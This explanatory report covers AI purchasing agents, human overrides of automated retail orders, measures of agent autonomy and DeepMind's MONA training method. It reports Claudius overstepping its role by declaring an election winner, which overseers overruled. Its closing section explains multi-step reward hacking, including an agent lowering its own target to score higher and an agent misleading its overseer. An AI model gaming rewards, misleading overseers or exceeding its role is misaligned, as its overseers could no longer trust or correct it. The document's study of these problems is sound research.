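The supervisor ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so it often missed Claudius's mistakes. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, was more successful. Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had a separate job and left Claudius free to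 focus on food and drink.

Targets for an agent have the same weakness as targets for a car maker's managers. A revenue goal leaves out costs, and a sales goal can reward selling below cost. A minimum margin suits this shop better because it limits the mistake that lost the most money. It would have worked more reliably as a rule in the checkout software than as advice from one agent to another, because the agent Seymour Cash could approve exceptions.

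### What people still decided

In both phases, Claudius chose the products, set the prices and answered customers. People delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. In the first phase, Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius. In the second, Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers, so a person had to check each purchase.

People also overrode the agents when a plan went wrong. An employee stopped Claudius from hiring a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When staff voted on a name for the supervising agent, Claudius treated the vote as an election for chief executive and announced that an employee had won. The project's overseers overruled this and gave the role to Seymour Cash, as they had planned. People intervened in these cases because they happened to see the conversation, whereas the check on purchases applied every time.

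The check did not always prevent bad purchases. In December 2025, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists test a similar pair of agents in their newsroom. Futurism reported that the shop started with $1,000 and was ruined after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

Andon Labs also put agents in charge of seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The agents made all the business decisions, and people helped with ordering and restocking for a fee (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June 2026 the work had led to shops and cafés run by AI.

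In Andon Labs' newer test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run real online businesses and also decide what kind to start. In early December 2026 it listed 15 businesses, including a translation service and a printer of funeral programmes. They had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so these balances are weak evidence so far of whether any of them will succeed.

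## Store managers and merchants who override automated orders

In Anthropic's office shop, a person could check every purchase. A large retailer places too many orders for that, so its managers have to choose which automated decisions to change. They may have information that the software lacks, but they may also be following a hunch or trying to meet a target, as Zillow's managers were. A retailer can test whether overrides help by applying them in some stores and ignoring them in others.

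### Keeping car parts that the software marked for removal

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a trial of this kind at a US chain that sells replacement car parts. Customers rarely wait for a back order because they need their cars, but demand for each part is so low that stock turns over only about once a year.

The chain's software forecast demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, the weather and past sales. It then recommended removing poor sellers. The merchants, who decide what the stores carry, rejected more than half of these recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

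For 12 months, the company followed the software's decisions in a random 15% of the affected stores and the merchants' decisions in the other 85%. It chose the stores separately for each part, so a part could be kept in one store and removed from another. Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

Overrides raised profitability by more than 23% on new parts but lowered it on mature and declining parts. The overall effect was negative because the vast majority of the parts were mature or declining. These results suggest that the company could have done better by accepting overrides only on new parts than by accepting all overrides or none.

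A new part has no sales history for the software to use, but merchants can ask suppliers about it. While a car is under warranty, dealers do the repairs and buy parts from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers learn which parts are selling before the chain does. The researchers found in interviews that merchants and suppliers exchange such information all the time. This is private information, meaning relevant knowledge that the person has but the software lacks. The trial did not test this explanation directly, because it varied whose decision the company followed, not what the merchants knew.

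### Moving supermarket orders away from busy days

Managers sometimes override an automated order even when they accept the forecast behind it, because the software's objective leaves out a cost. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets of one chain. The store managers consistently moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones. The researchers concluded that this improved on the system, which ignored the labour of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from having more products available.

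Suppose a shop's staff can shelve 300 cases a day, and each case above that costs 50 cents in overtime. The software orders 200 cases for Thursday and 400 for Friday. The manager moves 100 of Friday's cases to Thursday. Storing a case for an extra day costs 2 cents, so the change adds $2 in storage and saves $50 in overtime. An objective that includes only storage and shortage costs leaves out the overtime savings, so the override looks like a mistake.

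The company can correct this by adding the overtime to the objective:

$$\min \sum_t \left\{ h I_t + b B_t + w \max(0,\; x_t - L) \right\}$$

Here $I_t$ is the stock left at the end of day t, $B_t$ is the demand the shop could not meet, and $x_t$ is the number of cases that arrive. The storage cost is h, the shortage cost is b, L is the number of cases the staff can shelve in normal hours, and w is the overtime cost per case. With w at 50 cents, the software would move the 100 cases itself.

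If the company has no record of w, the overrides can help estimate it. A manager who brings cases forward by up to three days, but never by four, presumably expects to save between 6 and 8 cents a case. Van Donselaar and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale, using regression to relate managers' changes to product features such as how many days of demand one case covers and how much shelf space the product has. They then built a method that modified the automated orders in the same way.

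The method did better than the managers it copied, spreading the handling work more evenly across the week while keeping a similar amount of stock. It is based on management coefficients theory, which says that experienced managers make good decisions on average but apply their judgement inconsistently, so a formula fitted to their decisions can do better because it is consistent.

A warehouse can use the same correction. *Order Advancement in a Multi-Item Two-Echelon System*, a master's thesis, used data from a retail chain to calculate the effect of bringing store orders forward to even out the warehouse's work. In the calculations, this cut the warehouse's capacity shortage by 50% without causing major problems in the stores. The cut could reach 70% with slightly more stock in the stores' back rooms.

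Copying overrides is risky because a formula fitted to managers' decisions also picks up their private motives. A manager who moves deliveries to avoid working on Saturdays produces the same data as one who moves them to reduce overtime. Before adding an inferred cost to the objective, the company should check that it actually pays that cost.

Another study of a car-parts retailer found overrides that software should not copy. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole describe how managers changed a model's recommendations on which parts to stock. Some stores belonged to the company and others to independent owners, who were more worried about cash and suspected the model was a sales ploy. When managers overrode the model, they chose to stock less 7% of the time for company stores and 37% of the time for independent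 stores, where they often refused parts that would probably have sold. Software trained on these decisions would learn to leave the independent stores short of stock.

### Adjusted forecasts at four companies

Managers can also change an order indirectly by adjusting the demand forecast behind it. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and compared both the software's original figures and the staff's adjusted ones with actual sales. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at the three manufacturers, which made drugs, food and household cleaning products, but not at the fourth company, a retailer. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones.

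The errors below are percentages of actual sales and come from an earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006). The averages leave out the most extreme values.

| Companies | Direction of change | Changes in the wrong direction | Median error before and after | Average error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Up | 34.4% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 29.1% → 39.6% |
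| Manufacturers | Down | 28.3% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 46.9% → 26.6% |
| Retailer | Up | 50.6% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 32.1% → 64.9% |
| Retailer | Down | 20.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 40.9% → 28.5% |

At the manufacturers, upward changes lowered the median error but raised the average, because some of them were badly wrong. The average also rose partly because the error measure penalizes forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low. A forecast of 200 when sales are 100 counts as a 100% error, but a forecast of 100 when sales are 200 counts as only 50%. This difference cannot explain why about a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction.

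Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, attribute this mostly to optimism, especially about promotions. They calculated that if the manufacturers had allowed only downward changes, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 percentage points instead of 3.6. They do not recommend banning upward changes at most companies, because demand sometimes does rise.

The staff also reacted to noise, meaning random movements in sales that don't help predict future sales. In review meetings they studied the latest movements closely, often ignored older data, and found an explanation for almost every swing. Some of their changes to the forecasts were so small that Fildes and Goodwin suspected people made them to show they were doing their job. The food company's staff changed about nine forecasts in ten.

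The retailer's upward changes look very bad in the table, but its staff were often choosing how much to stock rather than predicting sales. If the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550 because that would cover all but the most extreme demand. Like the supermarket managers, they were allowing for a cost that the software's figure left out, in this case the cost of running out of stock.

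But they did it badly, because they had never worked out how often the company could accept running out, and a colleague who mistook the 550 for expected sales could base other decisions on the wrong figure. Fildes and Goodwin recommend forecasting the most likely demand first, then adjusting for the relative costs of having too much and too little.

### How much a person has to know

All three studies fit the rule that people improve an automated order when they have relevant information the system lacks, and make it worse when they react to noise. But the information has to be fairly good before it helps, because every change also introduces errors.

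Suppose demand will be either 80 or 120, with equal chances, and the software always forecasts 100. A merchant hears a rumour and changes the forecast to 80 or 120. If the rumour is right, the error falls from 20 to 0, but if it is wrong, the error doubles to 40. To beat the software on average squared error, the merchant has to be right more than 75% of the time. Changing the forecast by only 10 units lowers that threshold to 62.5%. At the three manufacturers, 74% of the larger upward changes and 55% of the smaller ones went in the right direction.

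Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in the appendix to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, give the general condition. Let ε be the error in the software's forecast (forecast minus demand) and η the merchant's change. The variance of the final error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon + \eta) = \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon, \eta)$$

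so the merchant reduces it only if

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon, \eta) < -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$$

The covariance is negative when the merchant tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. It is about zero when the merchant reacts only to noise, and the changes then add to the error. The condition concerns only the scatter of the errors, so a merchant can also help by correcting forecasts that are consistently too high or too low, which requires only checking past errors.

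### A later trial in which merchants raised profit

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025) reports a trial at a spare-parts chain where an algorithm used forecasts to manage stock. Merchants could change the forecasts for some products but not for others. Their changes removed more variance from the forecast error than they added (4,130 against 2,361), and profit was on average 4.92% higher than under full automation.

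Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from new products. Their average squared error, scaled by the number of stores, was 5.98 under automation and 2.35 with the merchants' changes, while the error for established products barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.25. Only 521 of the 17,476 products in the trial were new, so this result agrees closely with the earlier trial.

Profit followed a different pattern from accuracy. Merchants also raised profit on established products with high margins but lowered it on some groups of low-margin products. About 97% of the net gain came from the fifth of products that had earned the most gross margin the year before. Those products accounted for about 83% of all gross margin, which explains much of the concentration. Even so, the result suggests that merchants should spend their time on fewer products. The trial had 24 merchants, about one for every 730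 products, and they changed the forecasts for around 80% of the established ones.

Merchants lowered profit in the first trial, where they reversed the software's final decision, and raised it in the second, where they changed a forecast that the software used as an input. Changing an input may work better because the algorithm can still weigh the new forecast against its other information. Changing a single decision can also shift the problem elsewhere, as seems to have happened when California's grid operators held back one battery and the software drained another. But neither trial compared the two kinds of override directly, and the first covered only parts that the software had marked for removal, so the difference in results could come from the choice of products.

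### Whether managers override in the right places

A company could let managers judge when they know enough to intervene, but the evidence on whether they can do this is mixed. Choi and colleagues found that managers were slightly more likely to override the model on new parts and on parts with volatile demand, where their judgement helped most. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, and 5.71% higher for parts with volatile demand than for parts with steady demand.

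The managers also intervened too often. In the one product category that Choi and colleagues studied, managers overrode 48% of recommendations. Roughly four in five of these overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistaken. In another 10% of decisions, the managers accepted a recommendation that they could possibly have improved.

*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a summary of a field experiment with store managers, reports that managers departed most from the software when its recommendations were most accurate. They followed it more closely when demand was hard to forecast and their own judgement was most valuable. The researchers suggest that people accept help with difficult tasks but trust themselves to do easy ones.

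People may also fail to use the information they have. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only slightly more than half of the products. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of information the software lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. This is a problem for the rule, because access to private information does not guarantee a good override. Statistically correcting for the forecasters' usual biases did improve the adjusted forecasts.

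The Chinese online retailer Alibaba tried a system in which the algorithm's orders were final. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *AI vs. Human Buyers*, report that it reduced shortages and stock levels compared with human buyers. Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba, so the company was assessing its own system. According to Chicago Booth's *Robotic and human buyers*, the algorithms were best at slow-moving goods, such as toilet brushes, so buyers had more time for the top sellers. Buyers were still needed to talk to suppliers and to coordinate promotions and price changes with marketing staff.

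The boundary between the algorithm's work and human judgment also depends on what the company records. Alibaba's algorithm learned from data how long suppliers took to deliver and how much of each order they filled, which otherwise only an experienced buyer might have known. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) goes further and has a language-model agent adjust forecasts. The agent may make only certain kinds of change and must support each one with evidence.

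Companies could ask staff to record why they override automated orders. Good records could show that many managers are correcting for the same cost missing from the system. Fildes and Goodwin found that 69% of the companies they surveyed claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

### Overrides that pay off later

Even a randomised trial can give a misleading result about an override if it ends too soon. Suppose a merchant keeps a new part that costs $12 a year to hold. Nobody buys it in the first year, because the cars that use it are still under warranty. In each of the next three years it earns $30 before the holding cost. A 12-month trial would show a $12 loss, although the override gains $42 over four years.

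Kesavan and Kushwaha's trial lasted about as long as an average part took to sell. Overrides on new parts were profitable within that time, so a longer trial might have shown a larger gain. The researchers included the value of the parts left at the end in profit. When they excluded it, in a somewhat smaller sample, the software's overall advantage roughly tripled, but merchants still did better than the software on new parts and worse on older ones.

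Many company tests are much shorter. *ORPR* (2025) describes a 30-day trial of a new ordering model at JD.com, another Chinese online retailer. JD.com's managers chose products whose automated orders people seldom changed, so that overrides would not distort the comparison between the two algorithms. That was sensible, but it means the trial provides little evidence about products whose orders people often change.

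Managers may also need time to start using their discretion. According to *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, local managers at a pharmacy chain began setting prices only two months after they were allowed to. A 30-day trial would therefore have ended before they changed any prices.

A short trial can make a harmful override look good. An independent store owner who rejects an automated order for a slow-selling part saves cash immediately, but the lost sale may come months later. If the customer takes all their business to another shop, the profit on that part will not reflect the lost sales of other products, however long the trial runs.

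## Measuring how much an AI planner decides alone

A planner's autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person's involvement. A retailer that accepts managers' overrides on new products but not on old ones gives its planner more autonomy over the old ones. Authority is the range of decisions a planner may make. Software that reorders milk every night without asking anyone, but cannot order anything else, has high autonomy and little authority. An agent that can choose suppliers, change prices and sign contracts has broad authority, but its autonomy is low if it has to ask a manager before each step.

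A company can limit an agent's authority or its autonomy. The budget cap in the Beer Game limited the agents' authority by blocking orders they could not pay for, but nobody reviewed the orders they could afford. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, adds that instructions affect autonomy. Even if nobody has to approve its actions, an agent that must follow a detailed procedure decides less than one that may use its own judgement.

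### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's ability. A designer can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a weaker one work alone on a simple task. The paper defines five levels of autonomy, each named for the user's role.

| Level | Person's role | Division of work | Example in a supermarket |
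|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | A buyer asks for last December's sales, then enters the order herself |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the person can take over at any time | The agent orders tinned food while the buyer orders fruit and corrects some of the agent's orders |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, and the person can request changes | The agent drafts the month's orders, asks whether a local festival will raise demand, and revises the draft |
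| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action needs approval | The agent sends most orders itself but waits for approval of any above $5,000 |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision, and the person can only watch or switch it off | The agent sends every order, and the buyer reads the log |

Feng and colleagues think level 1 suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 suits large numbers of low-stakes decisions. They expect the risks of level 5 to outweigh the benefits in most cases. Exceptions include closed environments, such as simulations, and tasks where a person's involvement makes the result worse. Alibaba's ordering system, in which the algorithm's orders were final, was close to level 5.

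Level 4 can turn into level 5 without anyone deciding it. A buyer who must approve 200 orders a day may stop reading them. Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent this. IMDA suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. If a buyer approves every order within two seconds, they are probably only observing, as at level 5.

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level of autonomy by first running it on a set of tasks without help. If it does well enough, it is at level 5. If not, the testers let a person approve or reject its actions, then let the person give it advice, and so on until the agent passes. The result depends on both ability and design. An agent that places orders might fail without help because it orders badly, or because its designer made it wait for an approval that never came. A company would want to know the cause, since better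 planning would only be needed if the agent orders badly.

### A score based on tasks

In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) consider such levels too coarse and too dependent on the assessor's judgement. They propose a score that software can calculate continuously from a record of the agent's tasks.

Their framework covers delegation, consultation and collaboration. In delegation, a person or another system hands the agent a task to complete within set limits. In consultation, the agent remains responsible for the task but asks for information, a preference or approval before continuing. In collaboration, the agent and someone else plan or carry out the task together. The score leaves out collaboration and combines the other two:

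$$AS = w_1\,\frac{N_I}{N} + w_2\left(1 - \frac{N_C}{N}\right), \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

Here N is the number of tasks, $N_I$ is the number the agent created itself, and $N_C$ is the number it consulted someone about. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ cannot be negative, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose an ordering agent handles 20 tasks in a week. Its manager assigned 8 of them, and the agent created the other 12. It consulted the manager on 5 of the 20. With equal weights, the score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.675. A company more concerned about unsupervised decisions might set $w_2$ to 0.8, which raises the score to 0.72.

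Very different systems can have the same score. With equal weights, a program that carries out only assigned tasks and never asks a question scores 0.5, and so does an agent that invents all its own tasks and asks permission for each one. A company would learn more from the two rates than from the combined score.

The score also depends on how the agent divides its work. If the agent in the example recorded each of its own 12 tasks as two smaller ones, there would be 32 tasks, 24 of them its own. Its score would rise from 0.675 to about 0.80, even though it had placed the same orders and held the same five consultations. Every task also counts equally, so checking a shelf affects the score as much as signing a contract.

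The score counts the agent's consultations, so it also misses interruptions by a person who is watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it run without manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had changed how they supervised the agent. Most of these users were writing software, so buyers may behave differently.

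### The simulated supply chain

Trumpler and colleagues tested whether their score was related to cost in a 10-week version of the Beer Game. A language-model agent ran each of the four firms. Each week, a firm paid €1 for every unit it held and €2 for every unit it owed. Each agent's goals were to minimise its own firm's cost, limit the bullwhip effect, and meet at least 95% of demand.

The researchers wrote five prompts based on the five levels. In each run, they gave one firm one of these prompts and kept the other three firms at level 3. They ran each combination of firm and prompt 12 times, for 60 runs per firm and 240 in total. An agent could ask a user for approval, but the user was a simple program that always gave it.

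The table shows how a firm's cost changed, on average, when its autonomy score was 0.1 higher. The p-value is the chance of finding a link at least this strong if autonomy and cost were unrelated.

| Firm | Average cost | Change in cost per 0.1 of autonomy | p-value | Average share of demand met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€20 | 0.167 | 82% |
| Distributor | €211 | −€21 | 0.028 | 57% |
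| Wholesaler | €190 | +€6 | 0.573 | 64% |
| Retailer | €157 | +€7 | 0.018 | 29% |

More autonomy went with lower costs at the two firms nearest the factory and higher costs at the two nearest the customer. Trumpler and colleagues describe the overall link as weak. Only the distributor's and retailer's results have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, and neither is below the 0.0125 that a common correction for four tests requires. The evidence for a pattern along the chain is somewhat stronger. When the researchers analysed all the runs together, the effect of a 0.1 increase in autonomy on cost rose by about €11 with each step towards the customer (p = 0.015).

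They suggest that firms near the factory face more uncertainty and benefit from planning on their own initiative, while firms near the customer may need closer human oversight to avoid overreacting. The trial could not test the second part because the user approved everything and gave no advice, so a consultation could not correct a bad order at any firm.

The direction of cause is also unclear. An agent whose stock is out of control may ask for help more often, which lowers its autonomy score. High costs would then reduce measured autonomy, making it look as though autonomy had reduced costs. Agents nearer the factory did generally consult more. Comparing costs by the prompt each agent received would avoid this problem, because the researchers chose the prompts in advance.

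The short game also limits the result. It lasted ten weeks and orders took at least four to arrive, so a firm's orders in the last four weeks could not affect its own cost. The retailer started with 16 units and faced demand for 32 in the first four weeks, before any new order could arrive, so the rules probably made some shortage unavoidable. The retailer met only 29% of demand on average, and the result may not apply to agents that order well.

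Autonomy scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, but most were near the top of that range and the average was 0.83. The trial therefore contains little evidence about agents with low autonomy. It used one unnamed model and one pattern of demand. Since only one firm's prompt changed at a time, the trial doesn't show what would happen if a whole supply chain became more autonomous. The results are a good reason to test autonomy separately at each firm, but too weak to justify giving a factory's planner more freedom than a shop's.

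### Real people in place of automatic approval

How people were involved made a difference in a classroom experiment. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 participants manage stock for three products, using real demand data, and scored profit on a common scale where higher is better.

| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Person, with advice from conventional software | 0.466 |
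| Person, with advice from a language model that used the conventional software | 0.534 |
| Language model, with optional guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Language model alone | 0.482 |

People did best when they made the final decision on every order after reading the model's recommendation and reasoning. They could step in when the model failed to detect a missing order. Periodic guidance did not clearly help, since it scored slightly below the model alone, within the margin of error.

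The most profitable arrangement had low autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale. But each participant could give one product full attention, which a buyer responsible for thousands of products cannot do. That buyer may realistically have to choose between giving a few orders close attention and hurriedly approving all of them.

### Competing advice for companies

In May 2026, the research firm Gartner (2026) advised companies to start by using AI agents for frequent, well-defined decisions whose results they can measure and whose errors cost little. Its examples include forecasting demand for products with stable sales and adjusting the settings of an automatic reordering system. Gartner considered negotiation between companies, changing cost trade-offs and ethical judgement to be poor candidates for AI agents before 2027. It also warned of "agent washing", in which vendors relabel ordinary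 automation as agents.

*Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (Gibson, 2026) reports Gartner's forecast that by 2030, only 5% of organisations automating supply chain planning will make at least 10% of their planning decisions autonomously. But in March, Gartner (2026) predicted that companies would resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031. Both forecasts could be right if most of those disruptions are small problems, such as a late truck, that don't count as planning decisions. The 10% figure is also hard to interpret, because a retailer that automates a million small orders and no contracts could easily pass it if each order counts as a decision.

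In the World Economic Forum article *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, Gieger and Metzger (2026) favour giving AI agents more autonomy within set limits. The agents would detect a disruption, compare responses and carry one out in minutes, a process that once took days. At first, people would approve the agents' proposals, and companies would record those decisions so that the agents could learn from them and gradually act more independently.

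Metzger is head of industry AI at SAP, which sells supply chain software, so his employer would benefit if companies followed this advice. The article does acknowledge that a poorly governed system can make bad decisions faster and on a larger scale, and that companies with similar data and software could all rush to the same suppliers at once. Gartner also has a commercial interest, since it sells advice about technology purchases.

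Despite their different emphases, both sides want limits on what agents may do, records of their decisions and clear points at which a person takes over. Another SAP executive, David Vallejo, told TechTarget that many low-impact decisions can be made without people, but businesses still want a person involved when a decision affects several companies. He thinks customers' lack of trust limits autonomy more than the technology does. Gartner puts more of the blame on the products, saying most cannot yet plan from start to finish alone.

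Executives have also become more cautious. MH&L's *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations* describes a Capgemini survey of 1,000 executives in which 25% expected fully automated supply chains within three to five years, down from 37% in 2025, and 84% said people must keep the authority to validate AI decisions.

The strongest argument for Gieger and Metzger's position is that waiting for a person can delay a decision until it is too late. On 6 September 2022, California's grid operators stepped in too late to save much of the batteries' energy. Gartner's advice to begin where errors do little harm doesn't settle who should make a decision that cannot wait for a person. The operators could instead have set limits before the afternoon began, such as a minimum charge level for enough of the batteries.

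Gradually increasing an agent's autonomy depends on buyers reviewing its orders carefully. If they approve orders without reading them, the agent will appear in the record to be always right. A company could check the record by sending some obviously bad orders for approval and counting how many the buyers reject.

### Criteria for choosing a level

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists 11 characteristics of a task that matter when someone hands it to an AI agent, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result, and whether it can be undone. IMDA describes a simpler method at Dayos, a company that automates office work. Dayos scored its IT requests by the harm an error could do, its reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets,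 on its own. An engineer approves the agent's work on another 30%, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%.

The most useful criteria for a planner are reversibility, the delay before an error shows, the size of the commitment and the quality of the objective.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that requiring a person's approval changes who authorises an action, but not whether it can be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample were irreversible. The share would probably be much higher for a purchasing agent, because IMDA counts contracts and sales among the actions that are hard to reverse.

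The longer an error takes to show, the more times a planner can repeat it. Zillow kept buying homes for months before it learned how much it had made or lost on the earlier ones. Tomašev and colleagues consider a task's duration and how easily someone can check it, but even when a task is quick, its results may take much longer to appear. A company can sign a contract in a minute and may not know for a year whether it was a good one.

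A single error costs more when the planner makes a larger commitment. Suppose a company sells 400 units a week of a product that costs $10, but its planner forecasts 500. If the planner orders weekly and the company notices the error after three weeks, it has 300 extra units, worth $3,000, and can use them up by ordering less the following week. If the planner signs a contract for a year's supply on the same forecast, the company has to buy 5,200 more units than it can sell, for $52,000.

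Small decisions can still add up to a large commitment if they contain the same error. IMDA warns that one invented stock figure could lead an agent to order far too much in later steps. If the error in the weekly example affected 2,000 similar products, the extra stock would be worth $6 million after three weeks. The company therefore needs a limit on total orders as well as on each order.

Tomašev and colleagues and IMDA give less attention in their lists to the quality of the objective. A planner that places no value on leftover stock will make the same mistake at every level of autonomy unless someone corrects its plans. An approver helps only if they judge the plan by something better than the planner's metric. The US car maker's managers had the same cost-per-vehicle targets that encouraged overproduction, so their approval would not have prevented it.

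Together, these criteria suggest very different levels for three decisions about supply.

| | Weekly reorder | Yearly supply contract | New factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The company can order less next week | The company may have to pay to leave | The company may be able to sell it, probably at a loss |
| Delay before an error shows | Days or weeks | Months | Years |
| Size of the commitment | About a week's stock | A year's stock | Many years of capacity |
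| Quality of the objective | Good if it counts goods on order and values leftover stock | Weaker, because a supplier's reliability is hard to price | Poor, because it depends on products and demand many years ahead |
| Suitable level | 4 or 5, with spending limits | 2 or 3, without authority to sign | 1 |

The weekly reorder fits Gartner's description of a good starting point, but some products need a lower level of automation. Fresh food spoils before the company can correct a large order, and a new product has no sales history. In both cases a buyer could advise on the forecast while the planner continues to order everything else.

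For the yearly contract, the planner can compare suppliers and calculate the cost under several levels of demand, and the buyer can add what they know about each supplier. Not allowing the planner to sign protects the company even if the buyer pays little attention to the earlier steps. Very small contracts may not need this protection. According to Trumpler and colleagues, Pactum AI already automates many supplier negotiations for large companies such as Walmart. This suggests that the size of a contract matters more than the involvement of another company, which Gartner gave as one reason for caution.

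An AI planner can still do much of the calculation for a factory, such as testing how each site would perform if demand fell by a third. People should choose the site and the capacity, because the decision depends on what kind of company they want to run. Gibson reports Gartner's view that designing a supply network will continue to need human judgement. People can still choose badly, as they did in building China's car factories, which can make far more vehicles than the domestic market is expected to buy.

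The three decisions also produce evidence at very different rates. Suppose a planner makes 300 similar weekly orders without a serious mistake, and enough time has passed for any mistake to show. If the orders are independent, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of serious mistakes is below about 1%. After three good yearly contracts, it can rule out only rates above 63% with the same confidence. A company that builds one factory a decade will never have enough results to justify giving the planner more autonomy based on its record.

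## Training AI one step at a time with long-term approval

When the results of a decision take years to arrive, a company can have someone judge the decision in advance, and AI developers can do the same while training an agent. Most of the corrections described so far make a planner count more of the future, as when researchers trained Beer Game agents by charging each order with the costs of every later week. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind instead propose keeping the agent short-sighted and having an overseer, either a person or another AI model, score how useful each action is likely to be later. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

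### Reward hacking over several steps

MONA addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent acts early, in a way its designers would not want, to make a high score easier to get later. Farquhar and colleagues use the term for cases where at least two steps are needed together to produce the high score. A chatbot that flatters a user to get a good rating needs only one step, so MONA does not prevent it.

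Suppose a company lets an agent set a shop's sales target for the quarter and then run the shop. A manager rates the target from 0 to 1. At the end of the quarter, the agent also receives a score equal to the share of the target it reached.

| Target | Manager's rating | Units sold | Share of target reached | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | 0.9 | 800 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 800 units | 0.8 | 800 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

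Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it teaches the agent to set the lower target, even though the shop sells 800 units either way. MONA trains the choice of target only on the manager's rating, which is 0.9 for the higher target and 0.8 for the lower one, so the agent learns to set the higher target. The manager only has to think the higher target is slightly better, and doesn't have to suspect that the agent is making its own job easier. If the manager preferred the lower target, MONA would teach the agent to choose that one.

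### The two training objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action $a_t$ that maximises

$$r(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\tau-t}\, r(s_\tau, a_\tau)\right]$$

The first term is the reward for the current step, and the second is the expected total of all later rewards, discounted by γ. MONA replaces the second term with the overseer's forecast:

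$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Each action gets its own score, which later events never change.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. The MONA agent can still gain by influencing the overseer's current judgement, for instance by making a bad action look good.

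### How approval differs from a terminal value

Approval plays the same role in this formula as the terminal value does for a one-step planner. The shop in the example has 100 units to sell, at 5 each this week or 12 each next week. Without approval, a short-sighted agent sells everything now. If a manager's approval is worth 12 for each of the first 80 units kept, the agent sells 20 now and keeps 80, which is the best plan. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect approval makes a short-sighted agent act optimally, as a perfect terminal value does for a one-step planner.

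A designer can learn a terminal value from results, as the researchers with the simulated truck did when they trained a neural network on simulated driving. Approval, however, has to come from the overseer's forecast, which isn't checked against what the action led to. If the manager wrongly expects next week's price to be 4, the agent sells all 100 units now, and the score stays the same even when the actual price turns out to be 12.

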